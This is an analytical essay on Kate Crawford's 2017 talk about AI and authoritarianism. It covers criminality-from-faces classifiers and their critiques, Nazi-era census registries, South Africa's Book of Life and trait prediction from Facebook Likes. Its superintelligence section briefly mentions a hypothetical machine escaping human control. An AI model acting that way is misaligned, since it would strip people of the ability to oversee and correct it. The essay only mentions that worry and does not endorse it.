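# Kate Crawford's SXSW 2017 Talk "Dark Days: AI and the Rise of Fascism"

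## What Crawford said at SXSW and how the press reported it

"Dark Days: AI and the Rise of Fascism" was a talk that Kate Crawford gave on Sunday 12 March 2017 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a yearly festival of technology, film and music in Austin, Texas. Crawford, an Australian working at Microsoft Research, studies the social effects of large data systems and of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn rules from examples. She argued that AI suits the purposes of authoritarian politics, and that its spread was dangerous while such politics was gaining ground in the United States and Europe. Her examples included phrenology, the punched cards of Nazi Germany, Facebook, predictive policing and deportation software. What is known of the talk comes from press reports and one audience member's notes.

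### The speaker and the festival

In March 2017 Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. The year before, she had co-chaired AI Now, a White House symposium on the near-term effects of AI, and had written about AI and discrimination in the New York Times. She and Ryan Calo, a law and technology researcher, had also called in the journal Nature for ways to measure AI's effects on the people it is used on. *Why Equality and Social Impact Must Be Part of the A.I. Future* (Shepard, 2016), a profile in the festival's magazine, describes her as a former musician and television host who was mainly interested in whom AI was already affecting. She told Shepard that large sums were being invested in AI but that there was a "huge gap" in thinking about its impacts. She has continued to work on the subject, and by March 2026 she was a research professor at the University of Southern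 California and co-creator of *Calculating Empires*, a 24-metre mural that follows data systems from knotted ropes in Peru to the present (Fortune, 2026).

SXSW's own listings do not bill the talk as a keynote. In September 2016, SXSW listed Crawford as a Featured Speaker in its Intelligent Future track and named its keynote speakers separately. A week before the festival opened, SXSW (2017) listed eleven keynotes, and Crawford's was not among them. The festival's schedule page, SXSW's *Kate Crawford*, lists her talk from 5 to 6 p.m. with no keynote label.

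Donald Trump had been president for seven weeks, and the festival's programme reflected this. SXSWorld (2017), the festival magazine's March issue, advertised two days of sessions called "Tech Under Trump", which the organisers had put together after the November election. It also advertised a new journalism track, which it tied to the administration's "heated attacks on the media". Crawford's talk came three days before "Tech Under Trump" began and was not part of it. Shepherd Laughlin, who wrote up the festival for a marketing agency in *SXSW 2017* (Laughlin, 2017), found the mood subdued and closer to "a postmortem on what's gone wrong with technology" than to the usual celebration of Silicon Valley. The streaming company Hulu sent women dressed in red to walk silently around downtown Austin to advertise a television version of *The Handmaid's Tale*, Margaret Atwood's novel about a totalitarian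 religious state.

Companies were still promoting AI heavily. Laughlin judged that 2017 was the year AI came to stand in for "the future" at the festival, and reported that Disney explained how AI would bring audiences closer to its characters and that IBM showed visitors a system that helped them compose songs. Laughlin's long list of the festival's themes does not include Crawford's talk, which is some evidence that it was a small event.

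### The argument

*Artificial Intelligence as a Weapon for Hate and Racism*, a report in the American business magazine Black Enterprise, quotes Crawford's argument most fully. Crawford said that nationalism and fascism were on the rise in the United States, Spain, Germany and France, and that the turn to authoritarianism looked very different in each country. But she said that political scientists, unnamed in the quotation, had pointed to characteristics these movements share. They want to centralise power, track populations, demonise outsiders and "claim authority and neutrality without being held accountable".

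Crawford then turned to AI itself, which she said is "really, really good at centralizing power" and at claiming "a type of scientific neutrality without being transparent". So AI was spreading quickly at the same time as the movements that had the most use for it.

Crawford's claim is that AI suits these movements and is spreading as they rise. Crawford does not blame AI for their rise or call the technology itself fascist in any of the reported quotations, and the claim does not require engineers to mean any harm. Jean Tang, the founder of a copywriting agency, took notes in the audience and wrote in Marketsmiths' *Robots Love Sushi and the Rise of Fascism* that machine learning can drive the traits of fascism forward "however inadvertently".

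A classifier is a program that uses data about a person or thing to assign it to a category. Crawford gave the example of a car insurer that looks at people's Facebook posts and charges more to those who use exclamation marks, on the theory that exclamation marks are a sign of rashness. Only Black Enterprise reported this example. Here the classifier takes in the posts and outputs a category such as "rash" or "careful", and the insurer sets the price based on that category.

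The developers of a machine-learning system don't have to write the rule about exclamation marks themselves. They gather training data, labelled examples from which the system learns its rule. For the insurer, these might be the old posts of several thousand drivers, each driver marked as having crashed or not. The program searches for features that separate the two groups, then applies them to new customers. Whether someone crashed is a fairly objective fact, but many labels depend more on human judgment. An arrest or a conviction records what officials decided about a person, so a program that learns from such labels learns to imitate the officials, including their prejudices. This is why Crawford, as the online newspaper IBTimes UK reported, told the audience to be suspicious of anyone who describes a system as "free from bias" when people produced its data.

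A black box is a system whose reasons for an output are hidden from the people it affects. Sometimes the owner keeps the reasons secret, and sometimes nobody knows them. Shepard's profile gives the example of deep neural networks, the layered programs behind most recent AI, whose workings even specialists did not yet understand. In the profile, Crawford also cites an investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, into a program that scored defendants in Florida for their risk of reoffending. Black defendants were twice as likely to be wrongly marked as at risk of violent reoffending. The scores influenced sentences and probation terms, but neither defendants nor prosecutors understood how the program produced them. This made a score harder to challenge than the judgment of a probation officer, whom a defendant can cross-examine.

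The last term, registry, means a list of named people sorted by a trait such as religion, race or legal status. A clerk can keep one with a card index and no AI, but an AI classifier can fill in the trait for people who never declared it.

In the remarks Black Enterprise quotes, Crawford ties AI directly to only two of the four aims, centralised power and unaccountable authority. Her examples connect it to the other two. Registries help track populations, and programs that claim to identify criminals or terrorists by their faces help demonise outsiders.

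A government that wants to track a religious minority needs a system that works at least roughly, but one that wants to pass off a prejudice as science only needs people to believe in the system. Crawford described face-reading programs as a rerun of debunked science and thought them dangerous anyway. "Even great tools can be misapplied", she said, and the wrong conclusions they produce could be disastrous in the hands of people who want to "erase their accountability". So it is not enough for a critic to show that a product doesn't work, because a government can still use it as an excuse if people believe in it.

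One weakness of the talk is that its title refers to fascism, but the four aims would fit most dictatorships, including communist ones, and the reasoning is about authoritarian government in general. Another is that older tools, such as censuses, telephones and filing cabinets, served the same aims by helping states to centralise power and keep track of people. Crawford's own historical cases, the punched cards of Nazi Germany and the population records of apartheid South Africa, come from long before modern machine learning. AI's contribution has to be shown case by case. It might be the ability to guess what people have not disclosed, its scale, or decisions for which no official has to answer. On the last of these, IBTimes UK quoted Crawford as saying, "This is a fascist's dream. Power without accountability."

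### Superintelligence and present harm

Much of the public worry about AI in those years was instead about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human, which might escape human control. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, whose board by Shepard's account included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, published an open letter on priorities for AI research, with an accompanying document that ended with a warning of this kind. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton also presented an SXSW session on the subject, *Intelligent Machines Will Eat Their Young and Us*. According to its description, the session would offer ideas for safeguarding humanity from a superintelligence and explain why this "may not even be ...".

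In the interview with Shepard, four months before the talk, Crawford said that the worry tended to occupy people who were "already very wealthy" and generally white and male. She said that technology that dominates people and treats them unfairly was already in use, and that its effects on marginalised groups were "a much bigger concern to me than killer robots of the future". The profile sums up her view in Shepard's own phrase, "luxury concern".

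Crawford's answer combines a claim about priorities with a claim about who worries about superintelligence. The second has no bearing on whether the worry is sound, since a rich man can be right about a risk. The claim about priorities is better, because harms that people are suffering now are more certain than forecast ones. But it is strongest if superintelligence is a long way off, or if attention to one problem takes attention away from the other, and Crawford argued for neither in the interview. It was also easier to assume that superintelligence was a long way off in 2016 than it is in 2026.

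No account of the talk mentions Crawford repeating the remark on stage. Still, it explains why nearly all her examples were systems that people had built or were building, and what she wanted from the artists and writers who come to SXSW. AI appeared in popular culture as Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Crawford told Shepard that she would love to see Sam Esmail, the creator of the television drama *Mr. Robot*, treat AI as infrastructure, "like the water pipes", present in every school, shop and street.

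### The coverage

Olivia Solon's report for the Guardian came out on 13 March, the day after the talk, according to the entry *artificial intelligence could be exploited by fascist autocrats* in CheeLinks, a web catalogue of articles. Other outlets relied on her report. IBTimes UK credits the Guardian for Crawford's opening sentence. Futurism, a technology news site, prints that sentence word for word, and its version of the warning about "free from bias" also matches the one in IBTimes UK. The three reports probably go back to one reporter's notes or recording, so their agreement is poor corroboration of the quotations.

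Futurism also distorts the argument by saying that AI is dangerous because it carries human biases that "often correspond with the characteristics of fascist movements". The wish to centralise power is not a bias in training data. In the quotations that Black Enterprise printed, biased data make a system wrong about people, while the system appeals to authoritarians because it concentrates power and its reasoning is hidden. A program that identifies members of a religious minority, for example, would be more useful to a persecutor if engineers removed all its errors.

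Black Enterprise seems to have had its own reporter in the room. Its piece contains material that the Guardian group lacks, including the list of four countries, the insurer and the phrase "AI phrenology", and it ends with Crawford calling for a new resistance movement to monitor the harm AI can do. This makes it a useful check on the wording of the opening sentence, which differs between the two. In the Guardian's version, as IBTimes UK repeats it, Crawford spoke of "a step function increase in the spread of AI" (a sudden jump) alongside the rise of "ultra-nationalism, rightwing authoritarianism and fascism". In Black Enterprise, AI is merely "advancing", alongside the rise of "nationalism, of right-wing imperialism, and fascism".

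Crawford may have made the point twice in different words, but more likely one reporter misheard her and the Guardian's version is correct. The rest of her argument doesn't involve imperialism, and in Black Enterprise's own account she goes straight on to "the turn to authoritarianism". The magazine also printed "viscous circle" for "vicious circle" in her remarks on policing, so nobody there checked the transcript carefully. The quotations are good evidence of her general argument, but not of her exact wording where a single word matters.

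Tang's notes differ again, listing only three characteristics of fascism: the centralisation of power, the cataloguing of people and the lack of accountability. They leave out the demonising of outsiders. Tang's phone had died by then and the notes were taken by hand, which may explain the omission. Black Enterprise and Futurism both list four characteristics, so four is the safer count. Tang attended the talk, and the notes confirm the general shape of the argument and its ending, which Tang heard as "a note of hope" about removing bias and resisting.

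The Associated Press story, which the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post ran as *One more reason to worry about artificial intelligence*, also described another SXSW event, where Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, had brought two robots that were supposed to hold a conversation. The robots stayed silent for minutes while a dozen men with laptops tried to get the system running again, then managed a rudimentary exchange about whether sushi was better than ramen. The story sets this beside what it calls a new concern, that in the wrong hands AI could power the return of fascism. In the newspaper's headline, AI is fuelling fascism's rise, which is a stronger claim than Crawford's opening sentence, where the two rise together.

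The pairing is entertaining, and it brought back the robots that Crawford had hoped to get away from. The systems in her talk had to sort people into categories, which computers in 2017 were already doing for insurers, courts and police forces. Those systems did not have to converse, so readers could easily have been misled if they concluded from the clumsy robots that such machines were no danger to anyone's liberty.

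## Classification: judging character from faces

Crawford's main example of a dangerous classifier came from a paper posted online in November 2016, four months before her talk. In it, Xiaolin Wu, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wu's student Xi Zhang reported that a program could tell criminals from other people by their faces. Physiognomy, the belief that faces reveal character, is at least as old as Aristotle, and scientists had discarded it long before 2016. Wu and Zhang later said they had expected machine learning to refute it too.

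### The Shanghai study

Wu and Zhang, in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 who had no beards, scars or other markings. They collected 1,126 of these from the web and labelled the men in them "non-criminal". These men included waiters, truck drivers, lawyers and professors, and about half had university degrees. They labelled the other 730 men "criminal". Police had published 330 of those men's photographs as pictures of wanted suspects, and one city's police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

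The paper calls these 730 men convicted criminals, but police usually look for a suspect before any court has ruled, so up to 45% of the group may have been only suspects. The paper's counts of 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders also add up to 771, not 730. Nobody could check that the men from the web had never broken the law.

Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and evened out the brightness. Then they trained four kinds of classifier. Logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines used features the researchers had chosen, such as the positions of the eye corners and the tip of the nose. A convolutional neural network used the picture itself and learned which patterns to look for. They divided the photographs into ten parts, trained each classifier on nine and tested it on the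 tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

The neural network did best and gave the right label 89.51% of the time. A program that called every man in the collection innocent would have scored 61%, so this is a large improvement on doing nothing. Wu and Zhang also looked for the parts of the face that best separated the groups. By their own table, the "criminal" men had an upper lip about 20% more curved, an angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth about 23% narrower, and eyes about 6% closer together. (Their text swaps the first two percentages.)

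They considered another result more important. They measured the distance between two faces by counting the steps in a chain of similar faces connecting them. On average, two "criminal" faces were further apart than a "criminal" and a "non-criminal" face, and two "non-criminal" faces were the closest. They concluded that law-abiding men look more alike than "criminals" do, and called this a "law of normality".

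### Unusual faces and distrustful judges

Crawford explained the greater variety of the "criminal" faces differently. In her view, police and judges are more likely to distrust a man with an unusual face, and the label "criminal" reflects that distrust, so the program would have learned to imitate their judgments.

The study can't show that she was right, because Wu and Zhang had only faces and labels, and those would look the same whether unusual-looking men commit more crimes or are just convicted of more. To test her explanation, a researcher would need to know what the men had done, independently of what police and courts decided. The researcher could then check whether, among men who had committed the same offence, the unusual-looking ones were convicted more often.

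Other sources partly support Crawford. The Princeton psychologist Alexander Todorov wrote in Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* that people assign harsher prison sentences to those who look untrustworthy. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the 2017 lecture course Calling Bullshit, cites evidence that juries are more likely to find unattractive defendants guilty. But an unusual face isn't necessarily unattractive or untrustworthy-looking, and most of the jury research comes from the United States, whose courts work differently from China's.

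One of Wu and Zhang's own tests also fits her explanation. They blended the photographs into seven typical faces, four "criminal" and three "non-criminal", and asked 50 Chinese students which looked like criminals. Their answers tended to match the labels. If students share an idea of what a criminal looks like, judges may share it too, though the students may only have been reacting to a scowl.

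In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (May 2017), Wu and Zhang conceded that taking court convictions at face value as labels had been "a serious oversight on our part". This was a big concession, because their original paper had claimed that a classifier, unlike a human judge, has "no biases whatsoever". They still held that machine learning is neutral and that experts could supply unbiased labels, which here would mean correct verdicts not influenced by the defendant's looks. They did not explain how anyone would recognise such verdicts.

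### Smiles, collars and cameras

Other critics doubted that the program had learned anything about the men. In the 2017 essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov placed the study in the history of physiognomy and argued that such models are deeply flawed. Todorov put the objection most simply in his own article. In the study's six sample photographs, the "criminals" wore T-shirts and the "non-criminals" wore suits, and their expressions differed too. A powerful program would pick up on such differences and look accurate.

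Calling Bullshit argues that the program may have been detecting smiles. When people smile, the corners of the mouth move apart and the upper lip straightens, which would account for two of the three facial measurements that separated the groups. A man can pick a flattering picture for a company website, but he has no say in which picture the police put on a wanted notice. Smiling does not explain the third measurement, the distance between the eyes. The case study was also written without seeing the full collection, so it relies on the six samples and the blended faces.

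Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for smiling and sadness but not for "faint micro-expressions", such as whether a face was relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the blended "non-criminal" faces, only a more relaxed look. This hardly helps their case, since a man can look relaxed in one photograph and tense in the next, whether or not he is a criminal. They had a better answer on clothing, because they had cut the collars out before training. They apologised for having no information on the men's social class and guessed that accuracy would fall if they could control for it.

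They also defended the result with two experiments. In one, they gave the same photographs random labels, and the classifiers did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the programs had not simply memorised a small collection. But random labels also break the link between the label and the source of the photograph, so the test can't show whether the programs were detecting criminals or police photographs. In the other experiment, added in a revised version of the paper, they added random noise to the pictures to mask any traces of particular cameras. The neural network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 76.88%. That makes it unlikely that camera traces explain the whole result, but differences in facial expression could still be detected through the noise.

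Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily the source of a photograph can produce such a score. They took 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 ordinary portraits from two standard research collections, labelled the mugshots "criminal" and trained a simple classifier, which was right 95.86% of the time. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, of people who had almost certainly never been convicted of anything, and it labelled 63% of them criminals. This doesn't show that the same thing happened in Wu and Zhang's Shanghai study, which used different photographs. Wu and Zhang tested their classifiers on four new casual photographs of each of ten male students, but they reported only that the results were consistent more than 83% of the time, not how many students were classified as criminals.

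Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper in which the images for each label all come from a separate source. They also suggest fairer tests, such as identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. Until someone runs such a test, the difference in photo sources is the best explanation for the 89.51% accuracy. It requires no theory about crime or courts, and it might also explain the "law of normality", since portraits for company websites follow similar conventions. This explanation weakens Crawford's account as well as Wu and Zhang's, because a program that only distinguished website photos from police photos would have learned neither facial signs of criminality nor the prejudices of judges.

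Wu and Zhang's last argument was that the press had exaggerated the danger by ignoring the base rate, which is how common a trait is in the whole population. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, so 100,000 men would include 360 offenders. The classifier would correctly flag about 320 of them, but it would also wrongly flag 7% of the other 99,640, or nearly 7,000 men. A man the program flags as a criminal therefore has only a 4.39% chance of being one. The calculation is correct, though it favors the classifier by assuming that it would work as well on the street as it did on their photographs. They concluded that nobody should use the method in practice. Hollingsworth's *Chinese professor rejects racism charge over facial analysis research that 'identifies criminals'* reports Wu's complaint that Google researchers had resorted to "name calling" when they described the work as scientific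 racism.

### Faception and the older face-readers

Unlike Wu and Zhang, a start-up called Faception was selling its technology. Popular Science's *Start-up is selling AI that claims to identify terrorists* reports that the company said its software could pick out terrorists, paedophiles, professional poker players and "brand promoters" from their faces. ABA Journal's *Company claims its technology can pick out criminals by facial analysis* reports that Faception claimed 80% accuracy and said it had a contract with a homeland security agency. Its chief executive, Shai Gilboa, said, "Our personality is determined by our DNA and reflected in our face."

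Both halves of the theory are doubtful. Bowyer and colleagues found no evidence of a direct genetic link to criminal behaviour, and many mental disorders leave no mark on the face. The claimed 80% accuracy would be of little use even if it were true. If ten out of a million airport passengers were terrorists, software that was right about 80% of terrorists and 80% of everyone else would flag eight terrorists and about 200,000 innocent people.

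Black Enterprise reported that Crawford compared Faception to phrenology. Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from faces, is a closer match, because phrenologists used the shape of the skull. The closest precedent is the work of Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian doctor who examined hundreds of criminals. He concluded that many were born criminals and could be identified by their jaws, foreheads, eyes and ears. Later researchers rejected this work because it lacked a valid control group of comparable people who were not criminals. Wu and Zhang had a comparison group, but they made a version of the same mistake by taking it from a different source.

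Lombroso's influence on criminology is well established. The comparison with phrenology and physiognomy often includes the larger claim that these practices helped to justify slavery and Nazi persecution. Lombroso's failure doesn't prove that claim, which would require evidence of what slaveholders and Nazi officials cited in their defence. The press reports of the talk contain no such evidence, but Crawford's case against Faception doesn't depend on the larger claim.

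### Faces since 2017

Face-reading continued despite the criticism and publicity. In 2020 another pair of researchers published a criminality classifier, trained on police mugshots and ordinary portraits, with a claimed accuracy of 97%. Bowyer and colleagues criticized it in detail, and one of the pair told them that the paper would be retracted. In October 2025 *Face Value*, in The Saturday Evening Post, reported that start-ups were still promising to tell from a face whether someone was a terrorist, a criminal, gay or a good fit for a job.

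Claims about politics may be harder to dismiss. In 2021 Michal Kosinski of Stanford found that facial recognition software could judge a person's political orientation correctly 68% of the time, well above chance, even after controlling for demographic factors, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Do you have a conservative face* (2022). But photographs also reflect choices, and when people judge them, they seem to rely mostly on how someone has chosen to appear. Scientific American describes an early study in which people guessed men's sexual orientation correctly 58% of the time from pictures on dating sites, but only 52% of the time when the men's friends had posted the pictures. Accuracy in guessing social class also fell, from 57% to 51.5%, when the photographs were taken under standard conditions.

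The European Union has banned some of these uses since 2 February 2025. Article 5 of its AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. A product that computed someone's criminality from a photograph alone would probably break this rule. The rule exempts software that helps a human assess a suspect's involvement in a crime if the assessment already rests on objective facts linked to that crime.

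A separate ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer someone's race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It would apply to a company that sold guesses about people's politics based on their faces. The list does not include intelligence or honesty, and the ban exempts the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, including national security, also apply to the bans. The law is therefore weakest in the police and security services, where a persecuting government would want to use such a system.

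The EU amended the Act in 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment withdrew nothing already in force. The amendment took effect on 27 July and added bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The new bans were due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Authorities could act on the original bans from August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that about six months later none had announced any action.

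### Whether an autocrat needs accuracy

Some kinds of persecution, such as tracking members of an ethnic minority around a city, do need a classifier that works. Marketing material that came to light in 2019 showed the Chinese company Hikvision advertising a camera that could tell Uyghurs, a minority in conflict with the government in Beijing, from Han Chinese. Bowyer and colleagues think this is feasible because the two groups look different.

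A criminality classifier could hardly be used to catch criminals. By Wu and Zhang's own arithmetic, in a city with ten million men it would flag about 730,000, of whom some 32,000 would be offenders. But Bowyer and colleagues warn that if a government believes in such a system, it can lead to discrimination, and even deaths, "regardless of the correctness" of its output.

The program would also be a poor tool for a government that knew it was worthless and wanted only a pretext. It would flag about 7% of innocent men, so it would miss most of the government's opponents and accuse many of its supporters. To make the program flag its opponents, the government could lower the score at which a face counts as criminal, or put photographs of dissidents among the "criminal" training examples. If the government kept the program and the training data secret, the people accused would have no way of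 finding out about these changes.

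## Registries: from punched cards to Facebook

Crawford also warned that governments could use AI to build registries. According to Futurism, her historical examples were the Hollerith machines of Nazi Germany and the Book of Life, an identity document in apartheid South Africa. She said that Facebook was already a registry of Muslims.

Turning a registry into a means of persecution takes four steps. Someone records a trait, often for a routine purpose such as a census. Clerks or machines sort the records by that trait. Someone matches the sorted records to names and current addresses. Then officials act on the list, for example by sacking or arresting people. Different offices may take these steps years apart, so people can't know when they give the information how it will eventually be used.

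### The German censuses

Hollerith machines were electromechanical devices that sorted and counted punched cards, each holding one record. Herman Hollerith, an American engineer who had worked for the US census, invented them in the 1880s. In 1910 a German salesman, Willy Heidinger, licensed the technology and founded Dehomag. IBM owned 90% of Dehomag from 1922, according to the statistics magazine Significance.

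Dehomag supplied the cards and machines for the census of June 1933, a few months after Hitler took office. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum has a copy of the card, which has 60 numbered columns, each with the digits 0 to 9, and room for 28 kinds of information, including age, occupation, religion and district of residence. A clerk took a person's answers from the census form and punched a hole through the digit that stood for each one. A 1933 photograph, *German women at work in the offices of the German Census Bureau*, shows a board listing the codes, including 3 for Jews.

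A second machine sorted the cards by the holes in a chosen column, and a third counted them. To count the Jewish lawyers in one district, clerks could sort the cards by district, then by religion, then by occupation. Because they could punch only digits, they could not easily put a name on a card, though they could have used a number to trace it back to the census form.

The 1933 census asked about religion, so it missed people of Jewish descent who had converted. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 defined Jews by their grandparents instead, and the census of 17 May 1939 followed that definition. Zimmermann's *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung*, an article from the German Federal Archives, describes the extra card on which every household had to declare any Jewish grandparents. The government threatened heavy penalties for false answers but promised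 to use the cards only for statistics, and people returned them in sealed envelopes. The official count was 233,646 people with three or four Jewish grandparents and 84,674 with one or two. The extra cards gave their names, dates of birth and exact addresses.

### Who made the deportation lists

The journalist Edwin Black made IBM's Hollerith machines famous in 2001 with his book *IBM and the Holocaust*. According to *About IBM and the Holocaust*, a page on the book's website, Hitler "was able to automate his persecution of the Jews" with them. Ginsburg (2006), in *Technology and Representation II*, an essay for an MIT course, quotes Black calling IBM's help "indispensable" but also conceding that the Holocaust "would still have occurred without IBM". The reviewer Gabriel Schoenfeld pointed out that these two claims contradict each other.

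Historians had been arguing about this for years. Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth described the Nazi use of the machines in 1984. *Locating the victim* (Luebke and Milton, 1994) surveyed census-taking, tabulating machines and persecution. *Locating the victims* (Kistermann, 1997), published in the same journal, argued for the "nonrole" of punched cards and disputed that German authorities had used the census results in the Holocaust.

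The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum has published conflicting accounts of whether punched-card technology helped the Nazis find their victims. According to one of its exhibit labels, Hollerith technology "helped the regime locate its victims quickly and efficiently". But *Locating the Victims*, an entry in the museum's online encyclopedia, says that finding them "did not rely on modern technology". According to the entry, officials used the membership lists of Jewish communities, church records of converts, tax files and police files, and neighbours showed them where Jews lived.

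The encyclopedia entry is more convincing, at least for most of the victims. About 4.5 million of the six million lived in Poland, the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union, where the Germans would have found little such technology and had little need of it. In *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, a review of Black's book for the Los Angeles Times, the historian Saul Friedländer (2001) wrote that in most of eastern Europe the Germans ordered Jews to report to a certain place at a certain time, and they did. In Warsaw the occupiers counted the Jews in October 1939 and had the results within two days, probably thanks to Hollerith machines. When the deportations began in July 1942, the Jewish police drove 6,000 people a day to the assembly square without needing the census lists.

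The machines' role in deportations from Germany itself is harder to settle. Friedländer thought that lists made with them were "probably the basis" for these deportations. The Jewish Virtual Library, an online encyclopedia, counts a national register built on the 1939 census among the sources of the deportation lists. Zimmermann knows of no proof that officials used the extra cards for this purpose and thinks it rather unlikely, because the cards did not reach police registration offices until April and May 1941. This argument is weak, because systematic deportations from Germany began only that October, so the police had about five months to use the cards.

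Even if the police used them, a clerk could read a name and address off a paper card without a machine. The security police also had a card file of the Reich's non-German inhabitants. Michael Allen, a historian whom Ginsburg quotes, found that officials had compiled it by hand and marked the Jews in it with black tabs.

Black's critics made mistakes too. Segal's *An Open Letter about Edwin Black's "IBM and the Holocaust"* corrected factual errors in his own Nature review of the book. There is good evidence that the SS also used the machines to keep data on living prisoners. The headquarters of the concentration camps did this from 1942 so that administrators could find tailors, for example, and send them where they were needed.

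Counts without names can also do harm. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a study of how governments have misused population data, reports that the US Census Bureau published its first figures on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Bureau then gave the army, which was preparing to intern these people, maps showing how many lived on each city block. Soldiers with such a map don't need a list of names, because they can go to the right block and knock on doors. A Hollerith count of Jews by district could have served the same purpose.

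### The Netherlands, Belgium and France

Before the German invasion, Dutch officials had built a register of names and addresses to follow every resident "from cradle to grave". In 1938 the director of the statistics bureau praised it as a help to local government and social research. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, the head of the registration office, had adapted it to make special registers of Jews and Roma. Seltzer and Anderson judge that these registers and the accompanying identity cards played an important part in the arrests. In the Netherlands, 73% of Jews died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

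Black attributes the gap between the Netherlands and France to the Dutch use of Hollerith machines and to the courage of René Carmille, a French official who had such machines but never handed over lists of Jews. But Seltzer and Anderson list Carmille among the heads of statistical agencies whose plans for new data collection put vulnerable people at further risk. Both accounts could be true if Carmille first proposed the collection and then withheld the results.

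The three percentages can't show that registration caused the difference, let alone that machines did. The countries also differed in how the Germans governed them, how much the local police cooperated and how easily a family could hide or cross a border. Friedländer makes the sharper objection that nearly all the foreign Jews in France were deported, while most French Jews escaped. If a lack of lists had saved the French Jews, it should have saved the foreign Jews too.

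A comparison within the Netherlands is better evidence. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, although people without local friends or money should have been easier to catch. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registering. Both groups lived under the same occupiers in the same flat, crowded country, so most of the differences between nations don't affect this comparison. But the groups still differed in other ways. The refugees had already fled the Nazis once, and people wary enough to stay off a list were probably also quicker to hide.

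### The Book of Life

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required everyone to obtain an identity number, register an address and receive a racial classification. The government used the classifications to decide where people could live and who had to carry a pass.

In *Biometric State* (2014), the historian Keith Breckenridge traces how officials carried this out. He writes that in the 1951 census, untrained white census workers judged people's race by arbitrary and contradictory criteria. The Census Bureau transferred the answers to punched cards and used them to check the race that people claimed on their identity cards. Using the answers this way was illegal and broke the census form's promise that no government department would have access to them.

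Officials mostly accepted the race that white people claimed. They summoned many of those they suspected of being "Coloured", the state's term for people of mixed descent, and examined them in person. They also made Indians apply in person, with pictures taken by an official photographer. They registered Africans in a separate system of fingerprints and passes, which covered about ten million people by 1967.

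At first the law defined race by appearance and community acceptance, and avoided the question of ancestry. This suited the leaders of the ruling National Party. As H. J. Bronkhorst reminded them in parliament, few "amongst us" could claim to be "of pure white descent". From 1967 officials asked applicants for identity cards how the state had classified their parents, so a clerk's guess in 1951 could determine the racial classification of someone born years later. The categories had no basis apart from what officials had decided, so it is hard to say what would count as an error in the register.

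The name "Book of Life" refers to two versions of the project, which Breckenridge judges very differently in *The Book of Life* (2014). The first issued green identity cards in the 1950s and early 1960s and fixed the identities and races of six million people "with surprising success". Most of the work took place in five army huts, with too few staff and worn-out tabulating machines.

The second version had far more money, but Breckenridge calls it "a simple failure". In 1970 the government relaunched the register with a new IBM computer and built a thirty-storey black tower in Pretoria to house it. More than 500 clerks and data processors worked there. The new Book of Life was a 50-page booklet for whites, Coloureds and Indians. The state planned to keep a central file for each booklet, with the holder's current address, marriage certificate, and gun and driving licences. Applications overwhelmed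 the office within weeks. Six years later nearly half of the 7.5 million people meant to have a booklet still lacked one, and forgers easily copied the slips that served as driving licences.

The Book of Life supports Crawford's warning about registries, but it is a poor example of what computers add to them. The classification that shaped people's lives came from census forms, clerks and punched cards. The computer was supposed to keep track of everyone continuously, but this failed, largely because it depended on millions of people to apply and keep their papers up to date. Facebook doesn't have this problem, since its users update their records every day for their own reasons.

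### Facebook as a Muslim registry

Governments can protect minorities by not recording the trait that identifies them. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register, and Seltzer and Anderson call this kind of measure "the ultimate safeguard". Leaving religion out protects people much less if a classifier can guess it from other data.

IBTimes UK reported that Trump had indicated the US government might build a registry of Muslims. Crawford answered, "We already have that", and called Facebook "the default Muslim registry of the world". She cited Cambridge University research on predicting people's religion from what they "like" on social media.

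This was evidently the work of Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). Kosinski, who later tested whether software could predict people's politics from their faces, was then at Cambridge with Stillwell. Graepel worked for Microsoft Research, as Crawford did. The three researchers studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used the Facebook application myPersonality and shared their profiles and their Likes of pages, bands and products.

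The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 where the person had clicked the Like and a 0 elsewhere. They used singular-value decomposition, a standard method, to reduce the columns to 100 numbers per person that captured the main patterns of taste. They then used logistic regression to predict a trait from these numbers, and tested the model with the same ten-part method that Wu and Zhang later used on faces.

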